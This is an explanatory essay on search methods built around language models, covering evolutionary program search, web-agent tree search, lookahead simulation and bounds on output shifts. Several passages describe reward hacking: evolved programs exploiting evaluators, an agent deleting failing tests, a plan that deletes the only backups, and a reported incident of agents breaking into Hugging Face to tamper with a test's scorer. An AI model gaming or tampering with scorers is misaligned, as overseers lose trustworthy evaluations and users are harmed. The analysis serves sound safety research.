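In best-of-n, a candidate that exploits the scorer can displace the right answer, but it doesn't affect the other candidates. In an evolutionary search, it also becomes a parent of new candidates. With Vesper's settings, the software picks a parent from the top 20% of an island's programs 70% of the time. On an island of five programs, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs.

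Many of those programs would inherit the exploit and score just as well, displacing legitimate programs from the limited space. After 50 new programs, the software would copy the exploit to neighboring islands, and a second round of copying would spread it to all five. Islands protect variety only while no program scores far above the rest. Removing false scores after the search cleans up the results but can't recover the budget used to develop the programs that received them.

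Vesper therefore has a second agent, the inspector, read each program after the evaluator scores it and judge whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs cannot become parents. With the stronger of two generators, GPT-5.2-Codex, the inspector flagged 7.8% of programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the generator could consult a database of past attempts. With the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, it flagged none. In runs without inspection, only the stronger model produced programs with impossible scores. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more, though they compared just two models on one task.

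The effect on the final result is less clear. The paper reports that inspection helped the stronger model, but without the database, that model's best valid score was 2.63599 with or without inspection. With the database, the best score was slightly lower when inspection was used. The weaker model also did slightly worse with inspection, which used tokens but found nothing. So the search found excellent packings even with false scores in the population, perhaps because the exploits dominated the population late or never completely.

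The inspector was always the weaker model, and it is a learned scorer that can make errors. If it misses a certain kind of exploit, programs that use it survive and become parents, so a long search may select for exploits that the inspector classifies as legitimate.

### What accumulates

A winning program can contain ideas that the generator would have been very unlikely to combine in one attempt from the original prompt. The 15 mutations behind the matrix result changed the optimizer, the starting values and how the program measured its errors, and each new version could build on earlier ones.

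No component has to represent this whole course of improvement. The generator receives a parent program and perhaps a few others, the evaluator receives one candidate, and the selection rule uses stored scores. Vesper's agents could look up the full history of a run, but this had no clear benefit. In TTT-Discover, part of the progress also accumulates in the generator's weights.

The loop also does not need to predict where a program will lead. It scores each program as it stands, so a low-scoring program that is a necessary step toward an excellent one survives only if the rules for preserving variety happen to protect it. TTT-Discover comes closer to forecasting, because it values an earlier solution by the best result that has come from it. That estimate uses only past attempts, and until a solution is first used as a parent, the software has only the solution's own score.

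## Tree search over actions in websites and software

Evolutionary search can run each candidate program in isolation, so a bad candidate mostly wastes computing time. But trying an action on a live website can make lasting changes to things that the search needs later or that other people rely on.

In a tree of actions, each node is a state of an environment, such as a shop's website with two items in the cart. Each edge is an action, such as a click, a shell command or a purchase. The agent (the language model and the software that carries out its actions) usually sees only part of the state. For example, its browser shows the current page but not the stock records on the shop's server, which other customers' orders may be changing.

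### Language Agent Tree Search

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adapted Monte Carlo tree search to agents. In its method, LATS, each node stores the task, the actions so far and the environment's response to each. The program picks a node with the UCT rule, and the generator proposes several actions. The environment carries them out, and the same language model rates the results. The model therefore rates what actually happened, whereas RAP's language model had to predict where a block would end up. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, which the program adds to later prompts.

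One test of LATS used WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products. Using GPT-3.5 on 50 shopping requests, an ordinary agent bought a product that met every requirement 28% of the time. The success rate was 32% for the best of 30 independent attempts and 38% for LATS with 30 attempts. LATS fulfilled only three more requests than independent sampling, and it also tried five actions at each step, which gave it more chances within each attempt.

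An attempt in WebShop ends with a purchase, and the simulator then scores how well the product matched the request. LATS stops once it has bought the right product, but an unsuccessful run could buy 30 wrong ones. A real shop would charge for all of them and wouldn't score them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS only works where the agent can return to earlier states, but argue that many environments allow this, including programming and tool use.

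### Best-first search on web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested tree search on more realistic websites. VisualWebArena, their main benchmark, has 910 tasks on working replicas of a classified-ads site, a shop and Reddit. Their program keeps a list of states it could explore next and repeats one cycle:

1. It goes to the state on the list with the highest priority.
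2. A value function scores that state. GPT-4o sees the task and screenshots of the pages so far and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the right track (0.5) or has failed (0). The program averages 20 of these judgments, so 4 successes, 10 on track and 6 failures give 0.45.
3. The generator proposes actions 20 times, and the program adds the results of the five most common ones to the list. Their priority is the score of the page they came from.

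The cycle stops when a score passes a threshold or the program has examined 20 states. The agent then goes to the best state found. This is best-first search, which, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, doesn't pass results back up the tree.

To return to an earlier page, the program resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position or text that the agent has typed.

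With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a related benchmark that doesn't require understanding images. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates don't show what current agents can do. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues varied the budget and the scorer:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
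| Best of about seven whole attempts | 30% |
| Tree search, budget of 5 states | 32.0% |
| Tree search, budget of 20 states | 37.0% |
| Budget of 20, one judgment per state instead of 20 | 28.5% |
| Budget of 20, perfect scorer | 43.5% |

Five whole attempts used about as much compute as tree search with a budget of 5, and at that level tree search solved only around four more tasks out of 200. Its advantage was clearer at the larger budget, because the results from repeated whole attempts had stopped improving by about the seventh attempt.

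Much of the benefit depended on the scorer. Averaging 20 judgments instead of using one added 8.5 points, and a perfect scorer would have added another 6.5. But even with a perfect scorer, the agent failed on more than half of the tasks. Koh and colleagues limited it to five actions, and some tasks need ten or more.

### Why an online order is hard to undo

Researchers can reset these sites because they run them. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a blue kettle on a real site for under $40, to arrive by Friday. The shop has three, at $28, $33 and $38, but shows the delivery date only after checkout. A search that tried each branch and compared the results, as a search over text does, would place three orders totaling $99.

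The back button would return the browser to the checkout page, but the order would still exist. Cancelling it is another action, which leads to a new state with a cancelled order and a pending refund. If the agent had bought the last kettle in stock, another customer might have missed out on it before the order was cancelled.

To compare the three purchases without making them, the search needs one of the following:

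- **A reset.** Someone restores the shop's database after each order, as Koh and colleagues did with their replicas. Only the shop's owner could do this, and it would erase other customers' orders too.
- **A copy.** The agent places the orders in a duplicate of the shop, where no money changes hands. The duplicate would have to include the stock and delivery records that determine the date.
- **A prediction.** A model estimates what would happen after each order, and the agent then places only one.

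If the shop showed delivery dates on its product pages, the search could read all three pages and then place only one order. So a search can often do most of its exploring with harmless actions and leave the irreversible one until last.

Koh and colleagues suggest predicting which actions are destructive and keeping the search away from them, possibly by building the restriction into the value function. The restriction would have to apply to proposed actions, because the value function they tested scores a page only after the agent reaches it, and by then an order would already have been placed.

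### Searching around irreversible actions

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search that tries to leave irreversible actions until late. It treats scrolling, opening menus and following links as safe, and most button clicks as potentially destructive, with exceptions for labels like "search" or "back". After a click, it checks which type of request the browser sent to the server, because GET requests usually only retrieve data, while requests such as POST and DELETE usually change it.

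Once the agent takes a destructive action, the program discards every earlier state and makes the current one the new root of the tree. In the kettle example, the search could move freely between product pages until the agent placed an order. After that, it would have to plan from a state in which the order exists.

To return to an earlier state, the program first repeats the necessary steps in a second browser tab. It compares each page with a stored record and stops if they don't match. The second tab protects the agent's current page, but its requests go to the same server, so an order placed there is a real order.

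Only about 37% of the actions that the program flagged in advance changed stored data. A false alarm may just delay a useful action, but if the program misses a destructive action, its second check detects the change only after it has happened. HTTP request types are also only a rough guide to harm, because adding an item to a cart and paying for it often both use POST.

On WebArena's 812 tasks, success with GPT-4o rose from 24.4% with a budget of 5 steps to 54.6% with 20. A test on 155 of the tasks shows how much of this came from the tree:

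| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one proposed action at a time | 47.74% |
| Better action proposals, no tree search | 54.84% |
| With simple tree search added | 51.61% |
| Full system | 60.00% |

In WebOperator's tests, adding a simple tree search reduced the number of tasks solved by five. Handling destructive actions separately didn't make up for this loss, but better rules for choosing the next action did. The full system solved eight more tasks than the version without a tree. The basic agent already solved nearly half of the tasks, so better tree search can't explain most of the gap between WebOperator's 54.6% and the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reported.

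### Simulating an action before taking it

When an agent can't reset or copy its environment, it can use a language model to predict what each action would do. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a system called WebDreamer. For each candidate action, GPT-4o writes a short description of how the page would change, then scores the result by whether it would complete the task, make progress or be a mistake. The agent takes the action with the best average score, observes the real page and plans again, which makes this another case of receding-horizon control.

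For example, an agent looking for a computer disk might consider clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" in the search box. WebDreamer predicts the page that would follow each action and scores each predicted page. If the page for "Electronics" scores highest, WebDreamer performs only that click on the real website.

The main results, with GPT-4o making the predictions, were:

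| Benchmark | No search | WebDreamer | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks on real sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks on real sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer solved six fewer tasks than tree search, or seven fewer if its success rate was 23.2%, as another table in the same paper gives. But it was much faster. An average shopping task took about 1.5 minutes with no search, 3 minutes with WebDreamer and 13 minutes with tree search. Gu and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods on real sites because they couldn't reset the sites for tree search.

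The predictions seem to improve success beyond what scoring alone achieves. When the same model scored the candidate actions without first describing their effects, success improved only slightly over the agent with no search.

WebDreamer did best when it simulated one step ahead, and its lead shrank with two or three. To simulate a second step, the model has to make up an action on a page it has also made up, and it tended to choose actions that would help with the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. As a result, every branch seemed to be going fairly well, and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. Errors also accumulate. If each predicted step has an independent 90% chance of being right, all three steps are right only 73% of the time.

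More simulation also can't supply facts the model has no access to. The model can predict that clicking "Place order" leads to a confirmation page, but not the delivery date, which depends on the shop's records. It may still write "arrives Friday" because that fits the user's request. In the kettle example, prediction would avoid the extra orders but might not identify the right kettle.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict environments in text, describes several later web agents that use the same basic method of scoring simulated outcomes before acting. In *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), simulating five candidate actions at each step raised GPT-4o's success on WebShop from 19.0% to between 26.0% and 26.5%, depending on which of two models made the predictions. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 14.5% to between 24.0% and 25.5%. Each step took seven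 model calls.

*Seer* (2026) applies lookahead to research agents. It executes only the selected actions and adds only their real results to the agent's history, so later steps don't build on predicted results.

### How well current agents explore

In these systems, an outside program makes the agent compare several actions. Agents that decide how much to explore often explore too little. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Explore* with simple search problems, including a tree with a hidden reward at each node. An agent could check a limited number of nodes, each next to one it had already checked, and its score was the best reward it found. The highest rewards were in branches that began with low ones, while some branches that began with high rewards improved little.

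With 36, 48 and 60 checks, GPT-5 found 58%, 63% and 77% of the highest possible reward. The much smaller Qwen3-4B found 75%, 91% and 95%, so a stronger model didn't always explore better. A few lines of code that picked the next node at random, favoring those below high-scoring nodes, found 94%, 96% and 97%. Agents tended to follow one branch to the end, even when it was poor.

JafariRaviz and colleagues designed these problems to penalize early commitment, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks. They also ran GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, though the smaller GPT-5-mini did worse on this tree with reasoning than without it.

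Splitting the same number of checks among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved performance over a single run. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting can't beat the best possible single run on these tasks, so the agents' single runs must have been far from the best possible.

Giving an agent a copy of its environment doesn't ensure that it will use the copy well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents test actions in an exact copy of a game or robot task before taking them. In most cases, average performance got worse, except with the GPT-5 family. Across these and some visual question-answering tasks, some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the simulated results. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was deciding when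 to simulate and what to do with the result. WebDreamer's agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate, because its program runs a simulation before every action.

### Searching among the wrong plans

A search can also fail because the user's request rules out the best plans. The person who asked for a kettle by Friday might happily wait until Monday to save $10, but a search that treats Friday as a strict requirement will reject every kettle that arrives later, no matter how much it searches.

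In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents travel and shopping tasks in which a simulated user would accept a trade-off that the request didn't mention. For example, a user who asked for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. Before planning, agents could ask the user questions or show them possible plans, then revise the requirements.

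A fixed planner found an acceptable plan in 12% of cases with the original travel requests, and in 55% after one correct trade-off was added. The agents' own revisions allowed at most 32% of the acceptable plans, compared with over 52% for the single correct trade-off. These last two percentages give more weight to the plans the user would like most.

Agents mostly asked about preferences, which people often can't state until they see the options. With the same model and feedback limit, showing concrete plans worked better than asking questions. Zhang and colleagues put a trade-off into every task, so the results don't show how often real requests have this problem.

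### When the agent can act on the scorer

If an agent can change the scorer, or the files and pages the scorer reads, the search can try actions that interfere with scoring. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program, its score is the fraction of tests that pass, and it can edit the tests. Fixing the bug might take six edits, with no improvement in the score until the last one. Deleting the failing test takes one edit and immediately gives a perfect score. A search that ranks states by this score will probably find the deletion first.

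Some evolved programs also exploited their evaluators, but an agent with a shell or a web browser has many more ways to do so. The agent doesn't need a separate goal of cheating, because the search compares states by their scores and can favor a state where an altered test folder raises the score.

Moving the tests to another machine or making them read-only helps only if the agent can't reach them some other way, and an agent with network access may be able to reach more than its developer expects. An agent that doesn't know exactly how the scorer works can also benefit from finding out, because it can then choose later actions that score well.

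Agents can act on this incentive without tree search. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an August investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

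## How far each method can move output from what the model would produce unaided

Every search in the ordering can find outputs that the generator would rarely produce in one attempt. The searches can be compared by how much each can multiply such an output's probability under the base distribution. Best-of-n can multiply it by at most n, and a quantilizer by at most 1/q, whatever the scorer rewards.

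Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities behind the first ceiling. Let p be the base probability of an answer, and let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than it does. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns that answer with probability

F^n − (F − p)^n.

Only answers that score near the top become almost n times more likely. With n = 16, a rare answer with a middling score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

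### Selecting at every step

Now suppose a program builds an answer in T steps. At each step it draws n continuations of the partial answer, keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest. By the same argument as for whole answers, it keeps any particular step with at most n times the probability that the generator gives that step. The base probability of the whole answer is the product of its step probabilities, p₁p₂…p_T, so its probability under the search is at most

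np₁ × np₂ × … × np_T = n^T × p₁p₂…p_T.

With n = 16 and T = 10, the program draws 160 steps, and the ceiling is 16^10, or about 10^12. Best-of-160 over whole answers has a ceiling of 160 but generates ten times as much text. With the same amount of text, best-of-n could draw only 16 whole answers.

The limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows too, because the divergences of the steps add up. Ten rounds of best-of-16 can move the distribution by up to 18.4 nats, compared with 4.1 for best-of-160. Beirami and colleagues also bound the divergence for selecting text block by block, and note that this method generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller.

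Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the generator gets each step right with probability 0.1, and the scorer always recognizes a right step. A search that draws sixteen candidates at each step finds at least one right candidate with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 0.815, so it gets all ten steps right with probability 0.815^10, or about 13%. The search draws 160 steps in total. Best-of-160 draws 160 whole answers, each right with probability 0.1^10, so it succeeds about 1.6 times in 10^8 even with a perfect verifier. It would need about 1.4 billion whole answers to reach 13%.

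Selecting at every step therefore makes a correct answer more than a billion times as likely. The gain is still well below the ceiling, because each step becomes about 8 times as likely rather than 16. No method can make a step with a base probability of 0.1 more than 10 times as likely.

Richard Dawkins drew the same contrast in *The Blind Watchmaker*. In single-step selection every attempt starts from nothing, while in cumulative selection the end product of one generation is the starting point for the next, as Spiral Nature quotes him. His example was a program that turned a random string into "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" by repeatedly copying it with errors and keeping the copy closest to the target. According to *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, the program took 64 generations, and Dawkins estimated that the same computer would need about 10^30 years to produce the phrase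 by single-step selection.

The phrase has 28 characters, each from an alphabet of 27 (the letters and a space). Guessing the whole phrase at once takes about 10^40 attempts on average, while guessing one character at a time and keeping each correct one takes 28 × 27 = 756.

Dawkins acknowledged that his program selects toward a distant target, which natural selection doesn't do. Because the program compares every copy with the finished phrase, it can score partial progress perfectly. A search on an unsolved problem has no finished answer to compare with, so it must estimate whether a step is right.

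Stepwise selection also helps much less if an answer is rare because of a single step. Suppose nine steps are certain and the tenth has a probability of 10^−10. The whole answer is as rare as before, but sixteen draws at the difficult step make it only about 16 times as likely. The gain is large only when the difficulty is spread over many steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio between a desired distribution and the base distribution can be 2^H or more for a whole answer of H steps, even when the ratio for each step never exceeds 2. Sampling whole answers then takes time that grows exponentially with length, while sampling step by step with perfect scores takes time roughly proportional to length.

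### Ceilings for beams and trees

Beam search usually keeps several partial answers, which lowers the limit on how much more likely it can make any one answer. With a beam of 4 and 4 continuations of each, the program still makes 16 draws per step, but after the first step only 4 of them extend any one partial answer. Over ten steps, an answer can become at most 16 × 4^9 times as likely as it would be from the model unaided.

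| Search over ten steps | Text generated | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, whole answers | 160 steps | 16 |
| Best-of-160, whole answers | 1,600 steps | 160 |
| Beam of 4, with 4 continuations of each | 160 steps | 4.2 million |
| Best of 16 at each step | 160 steps | 1.1 trillion |

The same reasoning applies to Monte Carlo tree search. If the program draws at most k continuations from any node, an answer of T steps can become at most k^T times as likely. AlphaProof draws six tactics at nearly every state it reaches, so an unbranched proof of 50 tactics can become at most roughly 6^50, or about 10^39, times as likely.

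Numbers this large make the guarantee almost useless for ruling out rare disasters. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand over ten rounds of best-of-16, the base probability must be below about 10^−15. Confirming that by testing would take about 3 × 10^15 draws without a catastrophe, compared with three million for best-of-1,000.

This doesn't mean that stepwise search is likely to produce a catastrophe. It would approach the ceiling only if the scorer favored the harmful answer at every step, including early steps that may look harmless. But the bound no longer rules out a catastrophe, so any reassurance has to come from knowing what the scorer rewards.

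### When the step scorer is wrong

If the scorer in the ten-step problem picks a right step only 90% of the time when one is available, the success rate falls from 13% to 4.5%. At 50%, it falls to about 0.013%, which is still nearly 8,000 times the rate for best-of-160. So when whole answers almost never succeed, stepwise selection stays far ahead even if the scorer makes occasional random mistakes.

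As in beam search, a consistent mistake is much worse. If the scorer prefers a common wrong step to the right one at even one point in the solution, the search will almost always take the wrong step, however accurate the scorer is elsewhere.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a simple example of a small bias that grows with length. A generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and only strings without *c* are acceptable, so an ideal sampler would write *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the scorer is accurate except that it overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%, and the program picks each letter with probability proportional to its base probability times the score. The program then picks the letter *a* 52.4% of the time. A string of 100 letters has about two extra *a*s, which is hard to notice. A string of 10,000 has 238 extra, nearly five times the normal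 random variation, so the program's strings hardly overlap with the ideal sampler's.

A program that drew 16 letters at each step and kept the highest-scoring one would do far worse. Because "a" is overrated by 10%, the program would write it whenever at least one of the draws was an "a", which happens 99.8% of the time.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) calculates how accurate a step scorer has to be. It measures accuracy by the Bellman error, which compares a partial answer's score with the average score of its possible next steps. The two should be equal if the scores are consistent forecasts. Zhu and Lu prove that an error of order 1/T, where T is the number of steps, is small enough to reduce the computation needed for sampling from exponential in T to polynomial. The error has to shrink as T grows because errors can compound.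 As a rough illustration, an error factor of 1.1 per step compounds to nearly 14,000 over 100 steps, while a factor of 1.01 compounds to only 2.7.

Another remedy is to let the program delete steps. VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, chooses at random between adding a step and removing the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The program can therefore back out of a step that looked good when it was added but looks bad one step later. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this prevents small scoring errors from building up as the answer gets longer, provided that the scores of finished answers are exact. However, the number of moves needed grows at least with the square of the answer's length.

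*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows how much deletion alone can help. The experiment restarted a language model from points before mistakes it had made. The model then produced a correct completion 33% of the time. Deleting the last token before restarting raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%. The mistake had usually become likely several tokens before it appeared.

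### Feedback changes the reference

All these ceilings assume that the generator's probabilities for each step stay the same during the search. A search that puts test results or earlier answers in the prompt changes those probabilities.

Suppose a correct program has a probability of one in a billion under the original prompt. The generator's first attempt fails a test, and the search adds the failing input and the expected output to the prompt. The generator now writes the correct program half the time, so two more draws have a 75% chance of producing it. Selecting from two draws raised the probability under the new prompt by a factor of 1.5, within the limit of 2. But the program is now 750 million times as likely as it was under the original prompt, and the number of draws does not limit that factor.

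Even a small change to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's output probabilities. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model's output for a story prompt with its output when the prompt also asks for a particular style, such as a news article. Although the comparison covers only 32 tokens, the paper describes the largest ratio between the step probabilities under the two prompts as "extremely large and essentially impossible to compute", and reports an average of the ratio's logarithm instead.

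Adaptive branching search and evolutionary program search both rely on this effect. One way to recover a bound is to compare the search with the same loop, with the same feedback in its prompts, but with each parent picked at random from n candidates. Picking by score makes any particular choice at most n times as likely, so over T rounds selection can make an output at most n^T times as likely as it is under the random loop. But the random loop is a new system, and evidence that the generator is safe under its original prompt doesn't show that the loop is safe. The same applies to web agents, whose prompts fill up with pages that other people wrote.

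Training during the search removes the fixed reference. In the earlier AlphaProof example, training on variants raised the probability of a key tactic from 1 in 10,000 to 5%, a factor of 500 before any selection. Ten such increases in one proof would multiply to a factor of about 10^27. The search can still compare its output with the latest version of the generator, but each round of training replaces that version.

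A developer can keep a trained model close to its original version by penalizing the divergence between them, as is common in training on human preferences. This limits the average change, but rare outputs can still become much more likely. For example, raising one output's probability from one in a billion to one in twenty, a factor of 50 million, requires a divergence of less than one nat if all other outputs keep their relative probabilities.

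### Aiming at a distribution instead of a maximum

Some methods search step by step without always favoring the highest score. They first define a target distribution, usually

target probability ∝ base probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the score counts. If the score only marks answers as right or wrong, the target can simply be the base distribution with the wrong answers removed. Extra computation brings the output closer to this target. With best-of-n, by contrast, extra samples keep moving the output further from the base distribution.

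The score applies to finished answers, but the program has to choose between unfinished ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses "twist functions" to make the target available at every step. The ideal twist for a partial answer is the average of e^(r/β) over the ways the generator might finish it. This is a value estimate, which in practice a model has to learn.

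Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, uses such estimates to guide a group of partial answers called particles. The generator extends each particle by one step. The program weights each particle by the ratio of its new score to its old one, then draws the next group at random in proportion to the weights, so it may copy a high-weight particle several times and drop a low-weight one.

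If four first steps score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, each draw picks the first with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 20%. A correct step that scored 0.4 has a 59% chance of surviving the round, whereas beam search with a beam of one would delete it. In the worst case, all N particles could continue from the same partial answer at every step, so the ceiling is still N^T. The randomness makes it much less likely that a small scoring advantage will make them all do so.

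In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) tested particle filtering with small models and a budget of 64 generations per problem. On 500 MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 74.4%, compared with 58.6% for best-of-64 and 65.7% for a parallel form of beam search. The gaps were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math, which scored 87.0% with particle filtering, 83.0% with best-of-64 and 85.4% with beam search. The methods generate about the same amount of text, but particle filtering also calls the reward model at every step, and those calls aren't included in the budget.

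Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times per problem and found that 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of the same 500 problems. But they returned the particle with the highest score after the last step, so their method partly maximized the score. Gains can also be small. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to models that fill in a text gradually rather than from left to right. Four particles reached 82.2% accuracy on grade-school math, compared with 81.8% for best-of-4, and 41.7% on a programming benchmark, compared with 40.2%.

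Golowich and colleagues also prove that particle filtering approaches its target as the number of particles grows, if the step scores are good enough. In their bound, doubling the number of steps requires four times as many particles for the same accuracy. But when they varied how sharply the scorer separated good steps from bad ones, they often solved more problems with settings that moved the particles further from the target. They suspect that a sharper scorer removes more wrong solutions, though it also loses some right ones. Solving a math problem takes only one correct solution, so matching the full range of them brings no benefit.

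QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025) present in *Sample, Don't Search*, works with a series of complete answers. The program starts with an ordinary answer from the generator and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a random position in the current answer.
2. The generator rewrites everything after that position.
3. The program accepts the new answer with probability e^((new score − old score)/β) × old length/new length, or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Otherwise it keeps the old answer.

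With β = 0.5, the program always accepts a better answer of the same length, and 37% of the time it accepts one that scores half a point lower. Over many repetitions, the answers approach the target distribution. At the end, the program picks the most common answer by vote, or the most typical text if the task is open-ended.

Before the vote, QAlign can make an answer at most e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the base distribution, however long the program runs. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, so if R is 4 and β is 0.5, the limit is about 3,000. The simple acceptance rule depends on rewriting with the original prompt. Faria and Smith note that if the program instead prompted the model to improve its previous answer, it would have to calculate the answer's probabilities under both prompts to correct for this.

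With 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, QAlign averaged 67.1% on five benchmarks, against 53.5% for best-of-n. A plain majority vote, which doesn't use the reward model, scored 62.3%, so voting may account for much of QAlign's lead over best-of-n. In a separate test on grade-school math with a specialized reward model, best-of-n did better at first, but its error rate eventually rose with more samples, while QAlign's kept falling.

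### Large harmless shifts and small dangerous ones

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its danger. In the ten-step problem, stepwise selection made correct solutions a billion times as likely, which harms nobody if the problem is algebra. AlphaProof can shift output much further, but an unexpected Lean proof is harmless too.

A small shift can do more damage if the generator already proposes something harmful fairly often. Suppose an agent's developer asks for plans to cut storage costs, and 20% of the generator's plans delete the only backups. If the scorer measures only cost and those plans are the cheapest, best-of-10 will choose one 89% of the time. That is only 4.5 times the original probability, less than half of what the bound allows.

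The factor also doesn't measure what happens to the output afterwards. An engineer who reads the winning plan may notice that it deletes the backups and reject it, but a program that carries out the plan automatically will delete them.

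## Where filtering ends and planning begins

How far a search shifts the generator's output isn't enough to determine whether it is planning. Several researchers have tried to distinguish filtering from planning in other ways, mostly while debating what counts as an optimizer, and their definitions classify the seven kinds of search differently.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) splits optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any option it likes and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries and scores many settings in turn. A control process takes a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for instance, can fly only one route, so each turn affects both how well it does and which turns remain possible.

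Demski calls a filter the most basic kind of selection, and a limited one because it selects only once. Best-of-n fits this description. AlphaProof is a much stronger selection process, since it can restore any earlier proof state and only the finished proof counts. An agent placing orders in a live shop is a controller. LATS is a selection process in the WebShop simulator, where wrong purchases have no consequences, but it would be a controller in a real shop. The distinction therefore applies to a search in a particular setting, and may not be clear from the algorithm alone.

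Selection is also easier to measure than control. The obvious baseline for selection is a random option from the same pool, which for best-of-n is a single draw from the base distribution. A controller takes only one path, so measuring what it achieved requires deciding what would have happened otherwise, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Searches that put feedback in the prompt have the same problem, because they have to be compared with a hypothetical loop that picks parents at random.

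Most of the stronger searches combine filtering and planning. Demski points out that choosing what to evaluate next in an efficient search is a small control problem, because computation used on a poor choice can't be recovered. In Monte Carlo tree search, the PUCT rule makes this choice. Best-of-n has no such controller, since it always draws the next sample in the same way.

Control can also contain selection. A chess program has to play each game move by move, which is control, but it picks each move by searching through possible continuations, which is selection. WebDreamer has the same structure, because it compares predicted pages without affecting the real site and then makes one real click. Demski considers a controller with a search inside it clearly agent-like. He suspects that simpler systems also qualify, though, since a plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings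 without any apparent search.

### Searching a model or searching the world

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth thinks a different distinction usually underlies Demski's. Suppose someone is searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They can put the rocks on a balance one at a time and keep the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same search on the numbers. The first search uses the rocks themselves (the territory), while the second uses a model of them (the map).

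The spreadsheet adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a mislabeled rock, but people can reuse it to answer questions nobody had thought of when they weighed the rocks. Wentworth suggests that this ability to generalize may explain why searching a model seems more agent-like.

WebDreamer searches a model of the web. It compares pages predicted by GPT-4o, which can make such predictions for a huge range of sites and requests. The tree search by Koh and colleagues acts on the website itself and observes the pages that result. AlphaProof also searches actual states rather than predicted ones, since a proof state in Lean isn't a description of something elsewhere.

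A replica of a shop is harder to classify, because the agent does click on it, but the replica stands in for another shop. One commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that every model is a physical thing, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. That seems right for the replica. The practical question is whether an error in the replica, such as an outdated stock record, can mislead the agent about the real shop.

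### Inner structure and outward effect

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search.

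The generator, scorer and search program, treated as one system, meet this definition in all seven cases. Even best-of-n sampling searches possible outputs for one that scores well. The definition only excludes systems that don't search, so it can't be used to distinguish filtering from planning.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with mesa-optimizers, their term for neural networks that learn to run a search of their own, with an objective that no programmer specified. In the seven cases, people wrote the outer search, and anyone with access to the code can read it. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that building in such a search might make it less useful for a network to learn its own, but a generator may already search internally when a developer adds the outer program.

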